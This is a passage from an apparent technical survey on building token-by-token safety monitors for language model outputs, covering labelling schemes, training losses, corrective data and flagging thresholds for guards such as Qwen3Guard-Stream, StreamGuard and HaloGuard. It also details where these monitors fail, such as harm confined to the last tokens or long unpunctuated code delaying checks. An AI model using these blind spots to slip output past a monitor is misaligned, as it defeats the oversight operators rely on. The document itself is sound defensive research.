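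The problem is worse when the harmful examples come from a different model, as they often must, because the network can learn to recognise that model's style instead of the risk. The Qwen Team found that models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so they generated unsafe responses with models that had only been pre-trained, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base.

Copied labels also carry far less information than the same number of independent labels. For example, all 300 prefixes of a 300-token response share a single outcome.

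### Finding the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, learns the onset. Its builders started with one label per response and, as they explain in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, converted it into token labels in five steps:

1. For each token in an unsafe or controversial response, take the prefix that ends there and have several language models write continuations (rollouts).
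2. Join each continuation to the prefix and classify the result with the generative version of Qwen3Guard, which judges complete texts.
3. Keep the prefix as a candidate if at least 85% of these completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
4. Show each candidate to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with the instruction to judge only the words present and not to guess what follows.
5. Take the first prefix that passes both tests. Its last token is the onset. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

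The Qwen Team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot. Step 4 moves the label from where unsafe content can be predicted to where it starts. In the example, "the easiest way is to" would pass the 85% test with a value of 0.95, but a judge shown only those words should reject it.

The judge also guards against a second error. Because the onset is the first token to pass the 85% test, chance passes would tend to place it too early. Suppose the true share of harmful continuations is 75% at each of ten successive tokens, with 16 rollouts per token. Each token then has about a 20% chance of producing at least 14 harmful rollouts, which is enough to pass. The probability of at least one false pass across the ten tokens is about 89%.

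This procedure takes a lot of compute because every token up to the onset needs its own set of rollouts. *Predict, Don't React* also objects that onset labels refer to the tokens of one vocabulary, but that is easier to fix. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, for example, the data give the onset as a character position in the text, which a program can match to any model's tokens.

### Averaging the harm of rollouts

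StreamGuard, the guard that *Predict, Don't React* introduces, also learns from rollouts, but its developers use the share of harmful continuations directly as the label. For each chosen prefix, they sampled 16 continuations, four each from Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The generative Qwen3Guard scored each completed response for harm, and the average became the target:

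$$\hat V(\text{prefix})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad K=16.$$

The finished response kept its original label. A prefix that usually leads to harmless text gets a low target even if the response it came from was harmful.

With so few rollouts, each label is only a rough estimate. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and the true value is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

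For $p=0.3$ and $K=16$, the standard error is about 0.11, so a label of 0.5 or 0.1 would not be surprising. Halving that error would take 64 rollouts. A single copied label has a standard error of 0.46 at the same $p$. These errors are random and largely cancel out when a network learns from many prefixes, but the judge's mistakes don't. If the judge regularly calls a harmless kind of medical advice harmful, more rollouts will reduce the random error but won't correct the label.

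The developers compared the F1 scores of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on six sets of responses. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Both guards processed the text one token at a time, and Qwen3Guard-Stream ran in its strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe.

| Billions of weights (Qwen3Guard-Stream / StreamGuard) | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
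|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 1 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| 4 / 3 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 8 / 8 | 80.4 | 81.9 |

*Predict, Don't React* emphasises StreamGuard's 1.5-point lead at the largest size, but this is weak evidence that forecasting is a better target. The StreamGuard models in the table start from Llama 3 and the others from Qwen3, and the two groups were trained on different data. StreamGuard learned from the training portions of three of the six test sets. The Qwen3Guard figures come from its own developers' report. At 8 billion weights, StreamGuard's biggest lead was 4.6 points on SafeRLHF, a test set outside its training data. Without that test, its average lead falls to 0.8 points. None of the paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, trains the same network on onset labels. The results show that a guard can do about as well without onset labels.

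The paper also measures how early StreamGuard flags unsafe responses, using 813 in which the Qwen Team's annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of them before that sentence ended and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. But in 91% of these responses the marked sentence is the first one, so the test contains few responses that start well and then turn harmful, where forecasting should matter most. A guard could also score 100% by flagging every response at its first token. StreamGuard doesn't do this, since it flagged only 4.5% of the harmless responses in another test set, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6%.

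In StreamGuard's ablations, the guard flagged 93.8% of the 813 responses on time with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, and 85.9% with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The label a prefix gets therefore depends noticeably on which model continues it. StreamGuard's mixture of four models makes sense for a guard that has to work with any base model, but a parallel module serves only one, so that model should write the rollouts.

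Taking the worst of the 16 verdicts instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1% but increased false alarms on harmless responses from 4.5% to 6.8%. False alarms rose because taking the worst verdict exaggerates small risks. If a prefix has a 5% chance of ending badly, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 rollouts will end badly.

Labelling every token was unnecessary. The average F1 was 81.9 with targets at roughly every eighth token, and 82.0 with targets at each of the first 64 tokens and every fourth one after that. For a response of 300 tokens, the sparser labelling needs about 600 rollouts and the denser labelling nearly 2,000.

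### Learning from the next prefix

Temporal-difference learning avoids rollouts altogether by using the module's own later predictions as labels for its earlier ones. It relies on the fact that the value of a prefix equals the expected value of the next prefix. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) applies it to a language model's hidden states to estimate how difficult the model will find a question. If $\hat V_t$ is the module's score after token $t$, the error at that token is

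$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}R-\hat V_t & \text{if the response ends at token } t,\\ \hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training reduces the sum of the squared errors. It fits only the last prefix's score directly to the judge's verdict. It fits each earlier prefix's score to the score of the next prefix, so over many rounds of training the verdict comes to influence the scores all the way back to the start of the response.

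In the messages example, the prefix "is illegal." would have a target of 0.68 when the response continues with "That" and 0.04 when it continues with "I". These targets average 0.20, the correct score for the prefix. Copied labels would also average 0.20, but each would be 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The temporal-difference targets have a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the module can learn from fewer examples. However, the later scores may be wrong early in training, and using them as targets passes their errors back to earlier scores.

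The training program has to hold the later score fixed while it adjusts the earlier one. Otherwise it could reduce the error by pulling the later score towards the earlier one, away from the outcome that both should predict.

*The LLM Already Knows* also multiplies the next score, or the final reward, by a discount factor $\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, harm that is certain to occur 300 tokens later would count as only 0.05, so $\gamma$ must be 1 if the score is meant to be a probability.

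These targets are correct only if the base model drew the next token. CD-Q, a variant in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, avoids this restriction by averaging the scores of the possible next prefixes, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It can therefore learn from responses that other models wrote, as long as those responses have a final score, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training.

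### Labels at sentence ends

People find it hard to say which word makes a response harmful. The Qwen Team said they marked sentences in their test set because agreement between annotators was low, and they still discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also describes problems with automatic labels. It examines a dataset whose builders had a language model label sentences, then marked the content words in harmful sentences as harmful. A manual check found a lot of noise in the token labels. For its own benchmark, the report splits each response into sentences and labels the text up to the end of each one.

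Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to training data in *SentGuard*. They split responses at punctuation marks and cut them off at selected sentence ends to build a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They spread the cut-off points throughout safe responses, but in unsafe ones they placed more of them around the first sentence with evidence of harm, where a guard most needs to learn to tell safe text from unsafe. Each example has a final label of safe, uncertain or unsafe, as well as the level of risk, the type of harm and a description of what the response is doing.

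The labels are based on what is clear from the text so far, so this is an onset target that uses sentences instead of tokens. The judge no longer has to evaluate incomplete sentences such as "the easiest way is to", but harmful content in a long sentence can appear well before the guard evaluates it.

SentGuard is a 4-billion-weight language model that writes out its verdict. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest, one of these sets, SentGuard caught 88.7% within two sentences and the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8%, at similar false-alarm rates (4.5% and 4.0%).

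That is a large difference, but the measure doesn't match the labels, because Yu and colleagues count the two sentences from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. If a response turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that correctly waits until then counts as slow, and one that flags the harmless opening counts as fast. The results show that SentGuard flags unsafe responses early, but not whether it flags them at the right sentence.

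### Doing without token labels

A module can also learn to score tokens from labels that apply only to whole responses. Training combines the token scores into one number and compares it with the response's label. According to the overview of the field in *ADTGuard* (2026), builders have used the highest score so far, smoothed scores and averages over a window of tokens. When training uses the highest score, it pushes down the score of every token in a safe response, but an unsafe response needs only one high score somewhere. This fits the idea that a response is harmful if any part of it is, but the label doesn't show which part, so the network can match the label by giving a high score to a suspicious word near the beginning.

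In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a guard for complete texts must already detect signs of harm as it processes each token. They extract these signs from the guard's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Individual features often correspond to a recognisable concept.

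They first record each feature's highest activation anywhere in a response. For feature $j$, they then compare these maxima between unsafe and safe responses, using the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}.$$

They typically keep the 32 features with the highest $s_j$. A token's score is the sum of its activations on these features, each multiplied by $s_j$. It measures how strongly the token shows signs common in unsafe responses. It is neither the value nor an onset score, and it can fall again after a harmful passage.

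Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, though it relies on a trained guard and a trained autoencoder, and choosing the features takes labelled responses. It scored an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, against 77.0 for the best streaming guard they tested. The entire lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It was 3.4 points behind the same guard on BeaverTails and nearly level with it on Aegis 2.0. The guard that supplied its hidden states scored 63.2 on SafeRLHF. One possible explanation is that the examples used to select the features fitted the method to the SafeRLHF annotators' definition of harm. The experiment shows that token labels aren't always necessary, but not that doing without them is generally better.

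Fang and colleagues also had annotators mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful parts were easy to locate. NExT-Guard's first flags had about the same distribution over the length of the responses as the marked onsets. This doesn't prove that it found the right token in each response, since early flags on some can balance late flags on others. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard, SCM-7B, tended to fire earlier, which Fang and colleagues attributed to overreaction to keywords. Firing early would be a fault in an onset detector, which Qwen3Guard-Stream is supposed to be, but a success in a forecaster if the response does turn harmful.

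### Scores for correctness

The same definitions work for qualities other than safety. If $R=1$ means that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, the value is the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from here. These labels are easier to obtain because a program can compare the answer with the known solution, which removes the judge's errors. If the final score is a grade rather than a yes or no, the value becomes an expected grade, and Einbinder and colleagues suggest training with squared error.

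In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) built a token-level score for mathematical correctness without labelling any steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. The training taught the model to give the correct solution a higher overall score. It also made the model's hidden states at two points in the same correct solution more similar, and hidden states from a correct and an incorrect solution less similar.

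To score a token, Nath and colleagues compare its hidden state with the average final hidden state of correct solutions in the training data. Greater similarity indicates a more promising solution. In theory this similarity is proportional to $Q$, so it can rank partial solutions, but it isn't a probability. On complete solutions, the extra training raised the AUC of the model's overall score by about 0.05 on GSM8k and 0.09 on MATH, two standard tests. On partial solutions, that score improved steadily as more text became available, while an ordinary reward model, trained only to rank whole solutions, was erratic. That comparison used only 50 samples. In a larger application, they generated many solutions per problem and dropped the unpromising ones. This cut the number of generated tokens by up to 55%, with similar or better accuracy. Their scorer is a separate model with its own trained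 weights, so these results support the choice of target more than the design of a parallel module.

Onset and value differ more in mathematics than in safety, because a model can make an arithmetic error, notice it two lines later and still reach the right answer. In that case, the first wrong step is a poor guide to the outcome. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the value to define the point of failure. In a solution that ends up wrong, the failure is the step right after the last one at which the probability of success was above a threshold. If the values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the failure is at the fifth step, since the solution recovered from the drop at the third. This definition works only for a completed solution, because nobody could have known at the third step that a recovery would follow.

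Invented facts need another kind of label. Ghasemlou and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a response in which each token is coloured by factual correctness. Suppose the second sentence of a six-sentence biography gives a false date of birth. An onset label would stay at 1 for the remaining sentences even if they were all true, and a label copied from the whole response would mark the first sentence too. To show readers which claim is false, a builder has to label each claim separately and let the label return to 0 after the false one.

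A date also shows how much $V$ and $Q$ can differ. Suppose the text has reached "She was born in", the year is a single token, and the base model gives the correct year a probability of 0.6. If nothing else in the response can be false, then $V$, the probability that the response will contain a false fact, is 0.4 before the year is sampled. $Q$ is 0 for the correct year and 1 for every other year.

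## Training the module while the language model stays frozen

Ghasemlou and colleagues say their module can learn from "labeled training data" while the base model stays frozen, but they name no loss function, dataset or schedule. The details have to come from people who built such modules. Krishna and colleagues fully describe how they trained their side networks. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a module from Alibaba with 20 million weights that carries a running memory of the response from token to token. *ADTGuard* describes a module with about 16 million weights that chooses which of the base model's layers to take hidden states from at each token.

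### The procedure

The builder starts with prompts, responses and labels, which may be onsets, averages over rollouts or copied verdicts. Training then repeats these steps on small batches:

1. Put the prompt and response into the chat format that the base model uses, and run the frozen base model over the whole text once.
2. Give the module the hidden states it needs, either directly from this run or from disk.
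3. Compute the module's score $s_t$ at every position in the response.
4. Compare each score with its label $y_t$ and combine the errors into one loss, leaving out the prompt.
5. Work out the gradient of the loss for the module's weights $\phi$, and change only those weights.
6. After each pass through the data, measure the loss on responses kept out of training, and stop when it no longer falls.

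If $h_1,\dots,h_t$ are the hidden states up to position $t$, $\ell$ is the error at one token and $\eta$ is the step size, step 5 is

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\sum_t \ell\bigl(s_\phi(h_1,\dots,h_t),\,y_t\bigr).$$

During training, the base model processes finished responses rather than writing new ones. Because of the causal mask, its hidden state at position 50 is the same as if it had just written those 50 tokens. One run over a 300-token response therefore gives the module 300 scores to learn from.

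A builder can save the hidden states once or recompute them on every pass. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, a text of 300 tokens takes about 2.5 MB per layer. Storing 100,000 such texts takes about 250 GB for a probe on one layer and 7.9 TB for a side network connected to 32 layers. Saving them is sensible for a probe, but recomputing is more practical for a side network.

Packing several short texts into one sequence is a common way to save computation, but it can corrupt the hidden states. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports this problem in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where 18 of the 24 layers pass a running state from each token to the next. This state carried over from one packed text to another. In a test with two layers, hidden states for the same text differed by up to 0.23 depending on what came before it. A module trained on packed texts with such a base model would learn from hidden states that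 don't occur in normal use.

Training the module takes little compute. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 9,000 examples in about an hour on two graphics cards, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. Krishna and colleagues usually finished in two to three hours on a machine with eight cards. They allowed up to 20 passes through the data but stopped after three without improvement. A limit like this is advisable, since Fang and colleagues attribute severe overfitting to training on token labels.

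### Where the module's weights start

A linear probe can start training from almost any weights. Its loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, so a bad start only slows training. A side network has its own layers, and its starting weights can affect how well it performs after training.

Krishna and colleagues start theirs by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's predictions. In its usual form, distillation minimises

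$$\sum_a p_{\text{base}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p_{\text{side}}(a)}$$

at each position, where $a$ runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero only when the two networks give every next token the same probability. Krishna and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each on general text, up to 5.2 billion tokens in total, and then used 500,000 examples of instructions with answers. For their classifiers, they left out the connections to the base model at this stage. The side network first became a small language model in its own right and learned to use the base model's hidden states only when training on safety labels began.

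Distillation took one and a half to two days on eight cards, far longer than the training on labels. But a builder needs to do it only once for each base model, because modules that score different qualities can start from the same distilled network.

Sung and colleagues found a cheaper method. They copied the most important parts of the base model's own weight matrices into the side network. To shrink a matrix by a factor $r$, they gave each row $i$ the importance

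$$s_i=\sum_j |I_{ij}|,$$

kept the top $1/r$ of the rows, and removed the matching columns from the next matrix. Here $I_{ij}$ is either the weight itself or its average squared gradient on sample data. This worked better than random weights for side networks of every size they tried, and about as well as distillation. However, they kept their distillation small on purpose, so whether two days of it would produce a better safety score than copied rows is still an open question.

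The score head, the last linear step, can also cause trouble at the start of training. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from *HaloGuard 2.0*, which describes a streaming guard that has no frozen base model and trains all 0.8 billion weights of its own backbone. Applying its findings about data and losses to attached modules is therefore an inference.

Their guard's final hidden states have 1,024 numbers with a typical size of 4.2. If the head starts with random weights of typical size 0.02, its two outputs have a standard deviation of

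$$0.02\times4.2\times\sqrt{1024}\approx2.7.$$

The difference between the outputs then has a standard deviation of 3.8, and a difference of that size corresponds to a probability of 98%. The untrained guard was therefore close to certain about many tokens, and wrong about roughly half of them. The first gradient was very large, and the guard collapsed to the same prediction everywhere.

Starting the head at zero solved this. Every probability is then one half, and the loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The head can still learn, because the gradient for its weights is proportional to $(p-y)\,h$, and the hidden state $h$ isn't zero. The layers below it get no gradient on the first step and start to learn on the second. A side network under a badly scaled head could collapse in the same way, so a zero start is a sensible precaution there too.

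### The loss at each token

In a response that turns harmful partway through, the few tokens around the onset determine whether a module learns to react at the right moment. An ordinary average gives them little influence. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore trains on onset labels with a weighted loss, in which every token in a window of 16 positions either side of the onset counts $\lambda$ times. If $E_{\text{near}}$ is the total cross-entropy of the $n_{\text{near}}$ tokens in the window, and $E_{\text{far}}$ that of the $n_{\text{far}}$ tokens outside it, the loss is

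$$\frac{\lambda E_{\text{near}}+E_{\text{far}}}{\lambda n_{\text{near}}+n_{\text{far}}}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ was 5 in the first phase of training and 3 in the second. If a 300-token response turns harmful at token 120, the 33 tokens in the window make up 11% of the response but 38% of the total weight when $\lambda=5$. Safe responses and responses that are harmful from the first token have no transition from safe to harmful, so all their tokens get a weight of 1. The loss skips responses whose labels two judges disagreed on and unsafe responses that the length limit cut off before the harmful part.

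The extra weight also distorts the scores. Suppose a module can't distinguish two equally common kinds of passage, one from safe responses and one from just after the onset in unsafe responses. The correct score for both is 0.5, but the unsafe passages count five times as much, so the loss is lowest when the score is $5/(5+1)=0.83$. An operator who uses this loss should choose a threshold on held-out data and not treat the score as a probability. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports no run without the extra weight, so it is unknown how much the weight helps.

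Response length can also skew training. If the loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, a response of 600 tokens counts 20 times as much as one of 30. *ADTGuard* averages the loss within each response, then across responses, so every response has the same weight.

Neither *ADTGuard* nor Li and colleagues had token labels, so both designed the loss to impose an onset on the scores. Li and colleagues train the module to score the first ten tokens of every response as "safe" and the last ten according to the response's label. In between, they penalise any change in the score and add a further penalty when it falls. The penalty on falls suits an onset score but not a value, which must be able to fall.

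*ADTGuard* uses the response's label for every token on the first pass, then adjusts the targets for harmful responses according to where the module's own score rose on the previous pass. If $c_t$ is the share of the total rise that had occurred by token $t$, the new target is

$$q_t=\beta+(1-\beta)\,c_t,$$

and $\beta$ shrinks from pass to pass. Suppose the scores for five tokens were 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The rises are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so $c_t$ is 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the targets become 0.5, 0.55, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The method needs no extra labels or rollouts, but it builds on whatever the module learned on its first pass, right or wrong.

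A builder who has both token labels and whole-response labels can use them together. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a separate output on each kind and adds a third loss term that penalises contradictions between them, such as classifying a response as harmful when no token has a high score. The token labels come from FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses introduced in the same paper.

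### A guard that judged the prompt

A suitable loss doesn't help if the data lets a module get the labels right for the wrong reason. The developers of HaloGuard tested for this with 332 prompts, each paired with two responses. One response starts safely and turns harmful, and its twin stays safe throughout. Only the response separates them, so a guard that judges responses should flag the first and not the second. After training on ordinary data, the guard did this for 13.9% of the pairs, as *HaloGuard 2.0* reports:

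| Which response the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The developers concluded that the guard was classifying the prompt rather than the response. It gave both twins the same verdict in 86% of pairs, and its first flag on the unsafe responses typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, 37.4% of false alarms on the standard test sets came within the first three tokens, when the response had hardly started. The developers also argue, much less convincingly, that a guard that used the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. A perfect guard never would, and getting 46 pairs right and none backwards suggests that this guard's verdicts depended partly on the responses.

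The training data explains most of this. Of its 144,721 unsafe responses, 97.8% were unsafe from the first token. The developers had used models with reduced safety training to write harmful responses, and such models tend to start complying at once. A guard that has to output "unsafe" at the first token can rely on little except the prompt.

However, a guard couldn't have fit the data using the prompt alone, because at least 45% of the responses to harmful prompts were safe. Many of these were presumably refusals, which a guard can recognise from a few stock phrases without learning how a safe explanation differs from a harmful one.

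An attached module could learn the same shortcut, since the base model's hidden states contain plenty of information about the prompt. Li and colleagues' rule for the first ten tokens would prevent an instant flag, but a module could still learn to raise its score after token ten whenever the prompt looks harmful. *ADTGuard*'s refinement might even preserve the shortcut. If the score is already high at the first token and this counts as a rise from zero, $c_t$ is close to 1 everywhere, and the new targets hardly differ from the old ones.

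### The corrective data

The first attempted fix was to relabel 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall, the share of unsafe responses that the guard catches, by 17 points. The guard had apparently learned that whole topics were safe, because the relabeled responses had no matching unsafe ones.

The developers then wrote twins for training as well, but used different language models for the safe and unsafe ones. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The developers partly blame differences in writing style, which the guard could have used to tell the twins apart. A test made in the same way as the training data can hide such a failure completely.

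In the final corrective set of 106,043 responses, the same language model wrote both responses in each pair. About half of the unsafe responses open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal, before the harmful part begins. The developers generated the two parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began. For the original data, they had relied on a judge to quote the first harmful passage. An independent judge checked the labels of every new pair.

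Even good corrective data didn't help when used in the obvious ways. The original guard had an average F1 of 72.8. In an earlier round of the work, further training on the corrective data alone brought it down to 69.1, and training a new guard on both datasets together gave 70.7. What worked was to train a copy of the original guard on the corrective data and then average the two sets of weights:

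$$\theta_{\text{released}}=\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{corrective}}.$$

The averaged guard scored 83.6, with 38% fewer false alarms. According to the developers, the corrective training fixed the shortcut but pushed the scores closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses well. They say averaging restored the spread. A builder could average two parallel modules the same way, as long as one started as a copy of the other.

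Averaging also undoes part of the repair. In an earlier round, the corrective guard alone caught 72.6% of onsets with an F1 of 76.3, while the equal average caught 47.6% with an F1 of 81.0. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair result for the released guard. Its higher F1 shows that it classifies the test responses better, but it may still be judging prompts.

The 10.8-point improvement is probably overstated as well. The developers work for Astroware AI, the company that released the guard, and they chose the corrective data partly by studying the guard's mistakes on the same six test sets. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test responses and set aside mistakes they traced to wrong labels or a different definition of harm. But training on new examples of the same kinds of mistake can still fit a guard to those tests.

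They split each test set in half, then used one half to choose the thresholds for flagging a response and the other to measure F1, which was 83.3. This held-out check shows that the thresholds weren't overfitted, but it can't show how the guard would do on a test that played no part in its development, because mistakes from both halves had already influenced the training data.

### Text from the base model itself

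Which language model writes the training responses matters even more for a parallel module than for a streaming guard. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls data on-policy if the model being trained wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. A parallel module writes no text, so for it the distinction depends on whether the base model wrote the data.

Hidden states reflect what the base model is about to write. Suppose the base model nearly always refuses harmful requests, but the harmful responses in the training data come from a model that refuses less often. At the end of a harmful prompt, the base model's hidden state points to a refusal, but the response in the data is harmful. The module can then learn to treat a coming refusal as a sign of a harmful response. In use, the base model does refuse, and the module wrongly flags the safe response.

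A second false clue could appear later in the text. The base model would give a low probability to almost every token of a harmful response written by another model, and its hidden states may reflect that. A module could then learn to detect improbable text instead of harm, and the clue would disappear once the base model wrote the responses itself. A builder can check for this risk by comparing the average probability the base model gives to the safe and unsafe training responses.

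Li and colleagues criticise earlier probes for being trained and tested on fixed datasets, where the protected model "never actually generates" the text. They built their own benchmark of 268,000 labelled responses by having ten open models answer the same kinds of prompts. They switched sampling off, so the benchmark has only one response per prompt from each model and leaves out the less likely responses that a model would sometimes write with sampling on. *ADTGuard* uses part of this benchmark, whose responses come from models tuned to follow instructions, but takes hidden states from models that have only been through pre-training. These models are therefore processing text that other models wrote, as in the earlier work that Li and colleagues criticise.

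Few studies measure how much it matters to train on the base model's own text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) comes closest, but it studies a different kind of module, a language model that learns to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Part of its training is to predict nearby words from a hidden state. When the researchers replaced web text with reasoning written by the model under study, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.274 over three training runs, where 0 is chance. The replacement changed the type of text as well as its author, so this gain may not be due to authorship. A different change, to conversational data, produced a larger gain. The result modestly supports using the base model's own text, but it is not direct evidence about supervision scores.

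The practical obstacle, which the Qwen Team also met, is that models with safety training rarely give harmful responses. Suppose a base model gives a harmful response to 1% of a set of difficult prompts. Collecting 5,000 harmful responses would then take 500,000 attempts, or 150 million tokens at 300 tokens each. That is only 3% of the tokens that Krishna and colleagues used for distillation, although generating text is slower than processing it. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same collection would take 150 billion tokens, and the builder will have to use another model for the harmful responses. The experience with HaloGuard suggests having that model write safe responses to the same prompts too, so that the module can't tell safe from unsafe by which model wrote the text.

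## Turning a running score into a decision

A trained module outputs a score at every token, and the operator must turn these scores into an action. The simplest action is to stop the response when the score gets too high. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists two milder options, which are to replace the rest of the response with a safe text or to let it finish and send it to a reviewer. All three need a rule for when a score counts as high, and a rule that rarely raises a false alarm on a single token can raise far too many over a whole response.

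### False alarms add up

Suppose a module wrongly gives a high score to 0.1% of the tokens in acceptable responses, and these mistakes are independent. If one high score is enough to stop a response, the chance of stopping an acceptable response of 500 tokens is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx0.39.$$

A module that correctly classifies 99.9% of the tokens in acceptable responses would cut off 39% of those responses. To cut off only 0.05% of them, it could make no more than about one mistake per million tokens.

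Requiring two high scores in a row is a simple way to reduce false alarms if mistakes on different tokens are independent. The probability that any two neighbouring tokens both score high by mistake is then one in a million. A 500-token response has 499 such pairs, so the false-alarm rate falls from 39% to 0.05%.

Real mistakes aren't independent. The prefix at token 201 is the prefix at token 200 plus one token, so a module that gets one of them wrong will usually get the other wrong too, and high scores come in runs. The table keeps the share of wrongly high scores at 0.1% and varies the chance that another high score follows a high one:

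| Chance that a high score follows a high score | Stopped after one high score | Stopped after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 39% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

When mistaken scores come in runs, the same number of mistakes falls in fewer responses, so the one-score rule has a lower false-alarm rate. Runs also remove most of the benefit of waiting for a second score.

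HaloGuard's scores tend to reflect the prompt, which is one source of such runs. In an intermediate version, the score at the first response token was already 0.59 on safe responses that the guard later flagged, compared with 0.24 on those it didn't. The prompt is still in the context at the next token, so waiting one more token won't correct this kind of mistake.

Yu and colleagues measured how false alarms accumulate by running guards designed for complete texts at every sentence end, using their own test set, StreamSafe. On finished responses, the generative Qwen3Guard with 8 billion weights had an F1 of 95.3 and WildGuard-7B 95.4. With repeated checks, each flagged about 45% of the safe responses at least once. Repetition is only part of the cause, because these guards were also judging unfinished text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is built for unfinished text, flagged 12.6% of the safe responses.

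### The rules in use

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response at token $i$ only if it has classified both token $i$ and token $i-1$ as unsafe or controversial. This adds a delay of one token. It also means that even a guard with perfect token labels couldn't flag a response whose only harmful token is the last one. For example, if a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the whole response is a wrong "Yes", the guard can't flag it unless a second token, such as a full stop, follows.

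HaloGuard has two thresholds to deal with such cases. If $p_t$ is its probability of harm at token $t$, it flags the response as soon as

$$p_t\ge0.975\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min(p_{t-1},p_t)\ge0.70.$$

The high threshold can catch an unsafe one-word answer, and the lower one catches a response that gradually becomes harmful without any one token standing out. Later low scores don't cancel the flag. The developers rejected rules based on long runs or averages over a window of tokens. Such rules do well on the standard test sets, where most unsafe responses are long, but they can't flag a very short one. The test sets contain so few short unsafe responses that missing them barely lowers the average test score.

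They relaxed this requirement for their multilingual guard, which needs three tokens in a row at 0.675 or above. SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, decides at the end of each sentence instead.

| Rule | Shortest delay after the onset | What it can miss even with accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream: two in a row | 1 token | harm in the last token only |
| HaloGuard: 0.975 once or 0.70 twice | none, or 1 token | harm in the last token only, if it scores below 0.975 |
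| Multilingual HaloGuard: 0.675 three times | 2 tokens | harm in the last two tokens only |
| SentGuard: every sentence end | the rest of the sentence | nothing because of its position |

SentGuard makes a final check when the response ends, so it can catch harm even in the last word. Its weakness is text with little punctuation, because a long block of code or an unpunctuated list could delay the next check for hundreds of tokens.

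The guard itself may take much longer than these built-in delays to recognise harm. In its developers' tests on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases. Reasoning is long and informal, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before complying or refusing.

No pair of thresholds suits all traffic either. Across six test sets, HaloGuard flagged 14.3% of safe responses and missed 19.5% of unsafe ones. With the same thresholds, it flagged 4.9% and missed 30.1% on WildGuardTest, but flagged 27.0% and missed 7.9% on Aegis 2.0. The developers estimate that setting thresholds separately for each test set would have raised average F1 by about three points. They rightly chose not to do this, because an operator can't know which test set a user's request resembles. But operators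 can choose thresholds using a sample of the traffic their guard will process.

### Buffers and serving speed

By the time a guard flags a response, the user may already have read the harmful part. For operators who can't accept this, *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

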